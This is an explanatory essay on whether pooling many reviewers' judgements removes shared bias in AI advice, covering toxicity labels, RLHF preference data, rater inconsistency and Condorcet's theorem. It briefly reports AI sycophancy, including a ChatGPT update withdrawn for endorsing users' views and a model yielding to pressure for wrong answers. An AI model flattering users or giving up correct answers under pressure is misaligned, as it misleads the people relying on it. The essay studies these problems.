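# Whether aggregating feedback from many people reduces systematic bias in automated advice

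## Automated advice, bias and noise

Automated advice is a recommendation, rating, classification or answer that a computer system gives to a person. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a question about a medicine and a website's ranking of restaurants. Most of these systems depend on human judgement at some stage. People have marked comments as abusive, picked the better of two answers or rated a restaurant, and the system turns those judgements into advice for others.

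A reviewer is anyone whose judgement goes into this process, such as a paid annotator, an expert, an ordinary user or sometimes another language model. A label is a reviewer's judgement of one item, such as "toxic" for a comment. Aggregation is any rule that turns several reviewers' judgements into one. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, list the familiar rules: taking the average, the median (the middle value when the judgements are ranked), or the answer that most people gave. Their definition also covers a rule that always copies the same person, so a rule can count as aggregation without improving accuracy.

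Developers collect many judgements partly because they expect individual mistakes to cancel out, and many do. Whether aggregation can also reduce mistakes that most reviewers share depends on where those mistakes come from and what the reviewers are there to do.

### How judgements become advice

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". At the launch, Google's *When computers learn to swear* reported that the model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of comments labeled by human reviewers. Between three and ten crowdsourced reviewers judged each comment, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023),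 and the final label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6. The model learned to predict these scores for comments that no reviewer had seen. Publishers use the scores to warn commenters, help moderators and let readers filter what they see. The service peaked at 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

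A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers first tune the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write several answers to the same prompt, ask people to rank or compare them, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. This last stage can also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and for one ChatGPT update the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. One user's click can therefore affect the answers other people get to different questions.

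A platform can give advice much more simply, by ranking items according to its users' ratings or votes. A restaurant guide averages diners' star ratings and lists the restaurants with the highest averages first. A question-and-answer site such as Stack Exchange counts votes and moves the most popular answer up the page.

### Bias and noise

Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next and tends to cancel in an average. Suppose five reviewers estimate the calories in a meal from a photograph, and a laboratory has measured the meal at 600. The reviewers write down 520, 570, 600, 630 and 680. Their estimates are off by 44 calories on average, but the errors fall on both sides of the truth, so the five estimates average exactly 600.

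Now suppose the cook used a good deal of oil, which nobody can see in a photograph. Five reviewers write down 430, 480, 510, 540 and 590. They differ from one another exactly as much as the first five did. Their average is 510, which is 90 too low, and the average miss of a single reviewer is also 90, so averaging has gained nothing. The median is 510 as well. A hundred more reviewers with the same photograph would settle the average more firmly near 510. This is bias, an error in a consistent direction, and because most of the reviewers have it, it is a shared bias. (The reviewer who wrote 590 did far better than the group, but without the laboratory nobody could have known whom to pick.)

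Averaging feedback from several people can cancel out their individual biases. If one reviewer always guesses low and another always guesses high, their errors offset each other in the average, as random noise would. But if the reviewers are biased in the same direction, the average will be biased too.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the distinction with teams at a shooting range. A noisy team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye. A biased team's shots, perhaps because its rifle has a bent gunsight, land close together in the wrong place. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, a viewer can still see which team's shots scatter but can't tell the accurate team from the biased one. Similarly, the two calorie groups' answer sheets look equally good without the laboratory's figure. Agreement among reviewers is therefore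 evidence of low noise, but it doesn't show whether they share a bias.

The hope that people place in crowds has a famous origin in a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the median of 787 legible entries was 1,207 pounds, against a measured weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected small copying errors in Galton's worksheets, which changed the median to 1,208 and the ox's weight to 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197, although half of the competitors had missed by about 35 pounds or more.

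Galton took the result as a point in favour of democratic judgement. It clearly demonstrates that noise cancels when many guesses are combined. But the conditions favoured accuracy, since there were prizes for good guesses, butchers and farmers took part, and no orator had tried to sway the crowd beforehand. The guesses turned out to have almost no shared bias, so the contest could not show how aggregation affects such bias.

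### Three faults with one name

People use "systematic bias" for at least three different faults, and aggregation acts differently on each.

The simplest kind of bias is a factual error in one direction. Perspective's labels had this problem. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to reviewers treated either condition as enough. A reviewer who followed the instructions perfectly could therefore depart from the definition only by calling too many comments toxic. Adding more such reviewers would not have corrected the error, because it came from the instructions.

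A system can make unequal errors across social groups even when its average error is zero. For example, a classifier that flags too many harmless comments from one group and misses abusive ones from another may flag about the right number overall. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training set. Jigsaw had checked the reviewers' labels for accuracy, but users still found that the model flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with such terms were labeled toxic. Each of those labels may have been right, but the model still learned to treat the terms as signs of abuse. More reviewers per comment would not have changed that, so the thing to try would have been a better selection of comments.

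Sometimes, though, the inequality comes from the reviewers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In 2019 they showed that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In 2022 they found that reviewers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In such cases, the choice of reviewers matters a great deal. Replacing them with language models is not an obvious solution, since 18 of the 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated speakers of African American Vernacular English as more toxic.

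The last fault is a preference for some quality other than correctness, and the best-known example is agreeableness. A sycophantic assistant endorses what the user believes or wants, even when it is wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of several changes, and acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

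Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and user approval for versions of one model with different standing instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement and gave a baseline version no special instructions. The two did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was correct in the end 81.9% of the time and the baseline 59.6%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, and the baseline 4.26 and 4.41.

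This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy scores come from factual questions and the ratings from debates about matters such as a four-day working week. Nobody in the experiment chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions also changed the tone of the replies along with their content, and people may simply have disliked the tone. Still, the result shows why approval is a poor stand-in for accuracy. The participants made no mistake in reporting what they liked. A developer who collects a thousand more such reports will measure more precisely what people like, but would be wrong to read the ratings as a measure of correctness.

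### What the reviewers are for

Whether a given lean counts as an error at all depends on why the developer asked people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train a chatbot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on choices between answers.)

In the extension role, reviewers stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI's researchers said of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences". When selecting reviewers, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers can overrule a reviewer in this role when they disagree.

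In the evidence role, reviewers tell the designers something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive. Coyne distinguishes these because they call for different reviewers. Expertise helps with checking the dose, while the usual way to learn a community's opinion is to ask a sample of people that resembles the community.

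In the authority role, reviewers' decisions bind the designers because the reviewers are a representative group with the standing to settle a question, something like a small legislature. Coyne would use this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election or decline to answer.

Six out of ten reviewers called the comment toxic, and how to check that result depends on the reviewers' role. If they were extending Jigsaw's judgement, their answer should be compared with what Jigsaw's staff would have said, and any mistake the staff make will pass as correct. If they were giving evidence about whether the comment drives people out of discussions, somebody could check by watching real discussions. If they were giving evidence about public opinion, 0.6 is an estimate of the share of the public who would call the comment toxic, and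 a large survey could check it. If they had the authority to decide what counts as toxic, they decided by six votes to four.

When feedback serves as evidence, whether aggregation reduced the bias is a factual question. Answering it requires comparing the pooled judgement and single reviewers' judgements against a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. Aggregation did not reduce the bias of the calorie reviewers who could not see the oil. The comparison may be expensive, and for public opinion one must first specify which public.

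The authority role has no such standard until someone decides whose view counts. Suppose ten reviewers judge another comment. Seven belong to a majority group, and one of them calls it toxic. Three belong to a minority group, and all three call it toxic. The toxic share is 40% if each person counts equally and 57% if each group does. A publisher who hides comments with a toxic share above 50% would show this one under the first rule and hide it under the second. The publisher cannot measure which figure has less bias, because the choice of weights determines what an unbiased figure would be. Gordon and colleagues write, in a passage that Coyne quotes, that "we have to make a choice", and their "jury learning" method makes the operator specify which groups decide and in what proportions.

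The meaning of disagreement among people giving feedback depends on their role. If they are estimating a dose, disagreement is probably noise, and averaging their answers helps. But when they have the authority to decide, the minority's dissent is part of the result, and a rule that removes it favors the majority. Developers often don't state which role they intend. Under the InstructGPT instructions, reviewers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a reviewer could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. Pooling labels collected under such instructions may average answers to different questions, in which case it is unclear what a reference standard for them would contain.

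## How personal judgement enters training data

A model trained on reviewers' labels learns to predict how reviewers would judge a new item. The labels don't separate what reflects the item from what reflects the reviewer, so the model learns both. Because it learns from thousands of judgements, one reviewer's mistake on one comment barely affects it, and its answers can be more consistent than any single reviewer's. But it also learns biases that most reviewers share. If they regularly score sarcasm as more toxic than it is, the best prediction of their labels is also too high, and training would push a model that scored sarcasm correctly toward the same error.

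Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the labels and checking how well it predicts them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that if the held-back labels come from the same pool of reviewers, they have the same bias, so a biased model passes. Detecting that bias requires a reference standard from outside the pool.

### The parts of a label

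Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from survey research to separate the sources of error in a label. For one reviewer judging one item on one occasion, their model comes to this:

label = true value + item difficulty + reviewer's tendency + momentary noise

Item difficulty is the error that an item tends to produce in everybody, for example because a sentence is ambiguous ("There is a bird in a cage that can talk"). A reviewer's tendency is an error that one person makes repeatedly. Someone without medical knowledge might wrongly deny that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures, and do so again a week later. Momentary noise is a slip, such as clicking the wrong button despite knowing that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

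Averaging many people's labels for an item removes most of the momentary noise in their judgements. It doesn't remove the error caused by the item's difficulty, which shifts every label by the same amount, or the average bias of the people hired. A model trained on the averages therefore learns the true value plus those two errors.

Chew and colleagues find errors by comparing labels with one another. They include no separate term for an error that the instructions cause in every reviewer on every item. An error that raises all the labels by the same amount does not change the differences between them.

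### Where the judgement comes in

Somebody has to pick the items before anyone can judge them. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, argue that datasets for AI safety contain too many clear extremes, such as graphic violence and plainly innocent requests, and too few of the borderline requests that systems are most likely to get wrong. They built a dataset with the opposite slant. A language model wrote 62,612 requests at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers kept 150, aiming for 64% from the three middle levels and 2% from the two ends. A hundred people then rated each request from 0 to 100. The labels in both kinds of dataset may be perfectly careful. But a filter that trains only on extremes gets no human guidance about the middle, and high agreement among its reviewers mostly shows that the questions were easy. Selection affects all reviewers alike, since nobody can label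 a request that isn't there. (It may also change the judgements themselves, because people judge a kind of case differently when it rarely comes up.)

All of a project's reviewers get the same instructions, so the instructions can lead them all into the same error. Perspective's reviewers, for instance, worked from a looser definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected rankings of chatbot responses from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to rely solely on personal opinion, whereas many similar projects provide a rubric. Someone who enjoys a chatty but slightly inaccurate answer should rank it first when asked for personal opinion and lower under a rubric that puts accuracy first. Personal opinion suits a dataset about taste, but a developer who used the same rankings to teach a model about medicines would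 build in a shared error, even though every reviewer had followed the instructions.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) looked at 14 collections of language-understanding questions written by crowdworkers and found that the writers had repeated patterns from the examples in their instructions.

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which reviewers judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Reviewers were less willing to report a violation than the features that caused it, perhaps because they thought of the person who would be punished.

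The wording of an item also affects how people score it, sometimes as noise and sometimes as a shared bias. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies pairs of requests in PluriHarms that ask for the same thing in different words. One pair asks how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and another asks how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. In each pair, between a fifth and a quarter of the reviewers scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. The average scores for the app requests were still close, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the wording moved reviewers in both directions. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. This 15-point gap is a shared bias, because reviewers in general judged the version that mentions "ignoring alarms" to be worse.

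When the reviewer is a language model, one choice of wording in the prompt can affect a whole dataset. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewordings of one labeling prompt that were meant to keep its meaning. Swapping in synonyms moved the results by 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. A version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

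The answer scale affects how much reviewers appear to agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five experts judged the aesthetics of images. All five agreed on 42% of pairs when choosing between two images, but gave the same score to only 6% of images when rating them individually from 1 to 5. Much of that gap arises because a choice offered three answers (counting a tie) and a rating offered five. But the experts' errors in ranking the images also varied more from person to person when they used ratings.

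The format of the content can also bias reviewers in the same direction. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had people judge the same content as text and as audio. Preferences between audio clips were weaker, so a cut-off chosen for text could count real preferences as ties. Later clips also had an advantage, which becomes a shared bias if every reviewer hears the clips in the same order, but noise if the developer shuffles the order for each person.

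Reviewers' judgements depend partly on their knowledge and beliefs, so the choice of whom to hire affects how much of that influence they share. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts labeled attempts at social influence before and after practice. The average number of consequences experts noted rose from 2.3 to 3.3, while the non-experts' average stayed at about 2.5. Noting more consequences doesn't necessarily mean noting more correct ones. A dataset labeled only by experts would contain the longer lists throughout.

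In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that reviewers' traits, including their politics, values and experience of online abuse, explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the requests explained 27%. Even if beliefs and background have a small effect on average, they can have a large effect on particular items. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labelers in Venezuela who made "errors" because the Spanish word covered a slightly different set of objects from the English one. Other Spanish speakers would presumably have made the same errors and agreed with one another.

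Working conditions may also affect labels, for example if a tired reviewer starts giving the same answer repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.45 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The rise was steady for two of the three, and their longest runs became more frequent in the batches where agreement fell fastest.

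*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a reviewer whose accuracy was nearly perfect for the first 120 of 200 images and then fell sharply. Another was unreliable at first, did well for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these reviewers because their accuracy drifted, and the average accuracy of all the reviewers was 94.9%, so such cases may be rare. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that longer sessions did not reduce data quality. Because people tire at different times, the effect of ordinary fatigue is mostly noise. It becomes a shared bias if fatigue shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, or if everyone sees the same items at the end of the session.

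### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think fatigue might bias reviewers' answers in one direction. They focus on people who compare chatbot answers under sustained stress, for instance after long exposure to accounts of abuse or self-harm. They define a rater state shift as a lasting, systematic change in a reviewer's mood, attention or self-regulation during the work, and call it a rater state confound when it affects which answer the reviewer picks. Reviewers who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may all shift in the same direction. The variation that Chew and colleagues treat as momentary noise would then not average out to zero.

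Suppose reviewers who are not under strain would choose answer A over answer B half the time, but a fifth of the judgements come from people under strain, which raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. The share choosing A is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%. Ten times as many judgements made under the same conditions would still give about 53%. This shift occurs even if the reviewers do not influence one another. If their judgements are also correlated, the expected shift is still 3 points but is harder to measure, because the judgements contain less independent evidence.

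This shows that a shared shift would survive aggregation, but not that one exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the fifth and the 15 points for illustration. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people have viewed large volumes of violent material with little support. They say that direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers is limited, and that the effect of strain on those people's choices is an open question.

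The rest of the paper sets out how to test this hypothesis. It predicts that strained reviewers come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. The direct test would be to follow individual reviewers and see whether this preference grows with exposure, but AI companies keep the necessary records private. If preferences stayed the same over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

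The other four predictions are about finished models. The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones. Models whose reviewers worked under different conditions should differ most on the trauma prompts. Affected models should validate users more often relative to how often they steer them toward help. They should also respond to ambiguous expressions of suicidal thoughts with support more often than with a stock refusal.

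Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet run the pilot study, which would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It would test whether the style can be measured reliably. It could reveal little about strained people, because GPT-4o, a language model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training. Finding the style in a model also would not establish where it came from, since a company may have wanted a warm chatbot.

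### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that reviewers often have no judgement to distort. They draw on a tradition of survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

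Ghafouri and colleagues rank answers by how much they reveal about the person. A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the person had no view but answered anyway. A constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, reveals something but may change with the wording. A genuine preference holds up over time and across wordings, although the person may not have fully settled it. The researchers add a category for measurement artifacts, which come from confusion about the task or careless reading.

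They propose four checks to tell these apart: asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two answers, and comparing a person's positions on several items that involve the same value. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. These checks catch people who contradict themselves, and comparing two wordings can also expose a shared reaction like the one to the reactor request. The checks miss errors that people make consistently. A reviewer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every time, as would a hundred reviewers with the same false belief about a medicine.

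No dataset the researchers examined was designed for all four checks, so they looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains the harm ratings described above. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

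Both counts include differences that may have been justified. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs involved an identical answer from the chatbot. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in substance, so one request was worse than the other. There was still considerable inconsistency in the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, where 29% of the comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

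The clearest examples are 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model. One reviewer scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. These proportions don't show how common each type is among reviewers in general, because the researchers looked only at contradictions and decided partly from the topic whether a real preference was plausible.

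In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers. They preferred the same answer again 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent reviewers flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and shifted the mean rating by 13.2 points out of 100. This suggests that the inconsistency was not only noise, since removing noise would not move the average in any particular direction.

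The paper's appendix supports smaller figures than 13.2 points and 18.6%. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the reviewers and the less consistent half, so keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of two results from simulated panels of five. Panels from the inconsistent half gave a different verdict from panels of all reviewers on 11 of the 150 requests. Panels from the consistent half did so on 17, so removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts.

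The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. It divides the spread of a reviewer's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so a reviewer who rates everything about self-harm near 90 will look consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one may not. This could partly explain the finding that consistent reviewers were also stricter. A developer who filters by this measure may also remove some of the reviewers who draw the most careful distinctions.

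The pooled verdict depends noticeably on which reviewers the developer keeps, but the data can't show which half was closer to the truth because PluriHarms has no reference standard for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency in advance.

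### When disagreement is information

Fleisig and colleagues object to treating dissenting labels as poor work, a habit they trace partly to a confusion between two senses of "bias". If a developer takes the average label as the truth, anyone whose label is far from it is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. A reviewer from the community that a comment is about may understand it better than the other reviewers, in which case the average is wrong. Deleting that reviewer's label would then make a shared bias worse and remove the only sign of it.

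Disagreement among labelers is worth preserving in tasks that measure people's views or values, such as whether a borderline request is harmful, but not on questions that a fact can settle. Disagreement about facts is still useful when it exposes an unclear question, as it sometimes does. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labelers who split over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", a disagreement that a clearer instruction might settle.

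For tasks that involve interpreting ordinary sentences, Chew and colleagues add a term to their model called personal interpretation, which is the stable way in which one reviewer understands one item. They tested the idea on 500 pairs of sentences. Four reviewers had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same four reviewers judged all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them.

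The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones, though this figure is inflated because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the labels. Yet reviewers were less likely to reject their own earlier answers on ambiguous items than on clear ones. They disagreed with one another but stood by their own answers, unlike the person who gave "Hello" scores of both 10 and 100.

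Chew and colleagues also offer a test of whether a task has one shared truth or several, based on how often each reviewer accepts answers from each of the others. A single truth is plausible if acceptance depends mainly on the item, but there may be several if it depends mainly on who wrote the answer and on the particular pairing of writer and reviewer. They conclude that their sentence task is closer to having several truths.

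Chew and colleagues' own numbers are more mixed. Differences in how strictly each person judged accounted for the most variance (1.16), but these need not reflect different readings of the sentences. Items accounted for 0.94, particular pairs of people for 0.23, and the writer of the answer for 0.02. With only four reviewers, it is safer to say that some items were hard for everyone and that some people also read them differently. Chew and colleagues also warn that two reviewers may agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

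Before treating disagreement as information, a developer should check that the dissenters would give the same answer again, and that they were answering the question the developer meant to ask. Both checks require keeping each person's answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot responses. Its first release contained only the mean of five reviewers' scores, so users could not tell a response that everyone found mediocre from one that some loved and others hated. A later update includes the individual ratings.

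## What averaging and majority voting remove and what they leave

After deciding whose labels to keep, developers usually average them or take a majority vote. Both methods reduce noise, but averaging leaves a shared bias unchanged, and majority voting can turn one into a wrong answer on nearly every item the bias affects.

### The error of an average

Imagine reviewers who score chatbot answers for accuracy from 0 to 100. Each score is the correct score plus a shared bias, b, plus that reviewer's noise, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of s. The average of n scores misses the correct score by b plus the average noise. Squaring that miss gives b², plus the square of the average noise, plus a cross term that comes to zero over many panels because the noise does. If the reviewers err independently, adding up their noise multiplies the variance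 s² by n, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. So:

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

With a shared bias of 6 points and a noise standard deviation of 10, one reviewer has an expected squared error of 36 + 100 = 136. Averaging 25 reviewers reduces this to 36 + 4 = 40, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 36. In points on the scale, the root-mean-square error falls from 11.7 to 6.3 and can't go below 6.

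The first few added reviewers reduce the error most. Adding four reviewers to the first cuts it from 136 to 56, and adding another twenty cuts it only to 40. From the third reviewer on, bias accounts for more than half of the remaining error. A developer with one reviewer would do better to hire a second, which cuts the error to 86, than to halve the bias with clearer instructions, which cuts it to 109. With 25 reviewers, halving the bias cuts the error to 13, which no number of additional reviewers could achieve.

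The formula counts a reviewer's personal lean as noise because leans in different directions cancel across a large random sample of people. But if the same five people label a whole dataset, their average lean affects every label and acts as a shared bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, says a designer should establish who judges repeatedly on any panel and what the judges have in common.

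A shared bias can leave some kinds of advice unchanged. If diners rate every restaurant half a star too high, a guide that ranks restaurants by average rating will list them in the same order as it would without the bias, but a guide that recommends every restaurant above four stars will recommend too many. If diners overrate only the restaurants with a view, the ranking will be wrong too.

### Reviewers who err together

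The term s²/n depends on the reviewers' noise being independent. Often it isn't, for example because two reviewers have read the same web page. Let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' noise, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Every pair of reviewers now adds to the variance of the total, and the noise variance left in the average is:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

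As n grows, the second part in the brackets shrinks toward zero and r stays. A panel of independent reviewers would leave the same amount of noise if its size were:

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example above, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 25 reviewers count as about 7.4 independent reviewers, and the expected squared error is 49.6 instead of 40. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so even a million such reviewers would count as fewer than ten.

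Arbuzov applies the same formula to the reviewers' lasting leans. Twelve evaluators whose leans correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they had the same training, remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. Their momentary noise, which Arbuzov treats as independent, still falls to 0.29 of one person's. The panel's scores become much more repeatable while staying almost as biased as a single member's. (The 0.9 is an illustration rather than a measurement.)

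A low correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias. If every reviewer scores every answer 6 points too high and otherwise errs independently, r is zero and the effective number equals the actual number, but the full 6-point bias remains. The effective number measures how much noise a panel has removed, so a developer who reports it still needs another way to find b. Some shared errors vary from item to item. The cook's hidden oil misled everyone about one meal but would not have misled them about a salad. Over a whole menu, such errors appear as correlation, but on the oily meal itself they act exactly like a shared bias.

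### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

In the 18th century, Nicolas de Condorcet proved that a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision on a yes-or-no question if each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters err independently. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

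If three reviewers are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 such reviewers, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

The theorem also implies that adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, a majority of 25 about 15%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that the probability of the less likely majority outcome shrinks exponentially as votes are added, whether reviewers are right more or less than half the time. The number of votes needed for a given reliability varies inversely with the square of the distance from one half,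 so reviewers who are right 55% of the time need roughly four times as many votes as reviewers who are right 60% of the time. At exactly one half, votes carry no information, so adding more does not help.

The calorie reviewers who couldn't see the oil illustrate why voting is riskier than averaging. Their average for the 600-calorie meal was 90 calories too low, an error no worse than a typical member's. Suppose the five reviewers instead vote on whether the meal has more than 550 calories. Only the one who wrote 590 would say yes, so the majority would be wrong, while a reviewer picked at random would have a 20% chance of being right. A bigger crowd looking at the same photograph would be wrong almost every time. Adding reviewers can therefore make a vote less accurate, whereas under the formula for averages it may not help but doesn't increase the expected squared error.

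The median has a similar weakness. Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to medians if each person has a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. The calorie reviewers fail the second half of that condition, so their median falls below the truth. If the direction and size of a bias are known, Dietrich and List mention that one can correct for it by taking a value above or below the median. The highest of the five estimates, 590, is off by only 10. But a developer who applied that rule to reviewers without the bias would create an error in the opposite direction.

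With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. If 40% of reviewers choose the right label and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, a large crowd will get it right. If 40% choose the right label and 50% choose the same wrong one, a large crowd will get it wrong. So the result depends on how often people make the same mistake, as well as how many mistakes they make.

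### Why a crowd can help on most items and harm on some

Condorcet's condition can hold for a set of items overall but fail for some of them. For example, a set of 100 comments might include 90 straightforward ones and 10 misleading ones, such as comments in a dialect that most reviewers misread. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time on the straightforward comments and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. One reviewer gets 72 of the 90 right and 3 of the 10, for a total of 75. A majority of nine gets about 88 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, for a total of 89. A very large crowd gets all 90 and none of the 10, for a total of 90.

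Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, so a developer who checks only that figure will see an improvement. But the share of misleading comments judged wrongly also rises, from most of them to all of them. If those comments come mainly from one community, its members get worse advice from the crowd than from a single reviewer picked at random.

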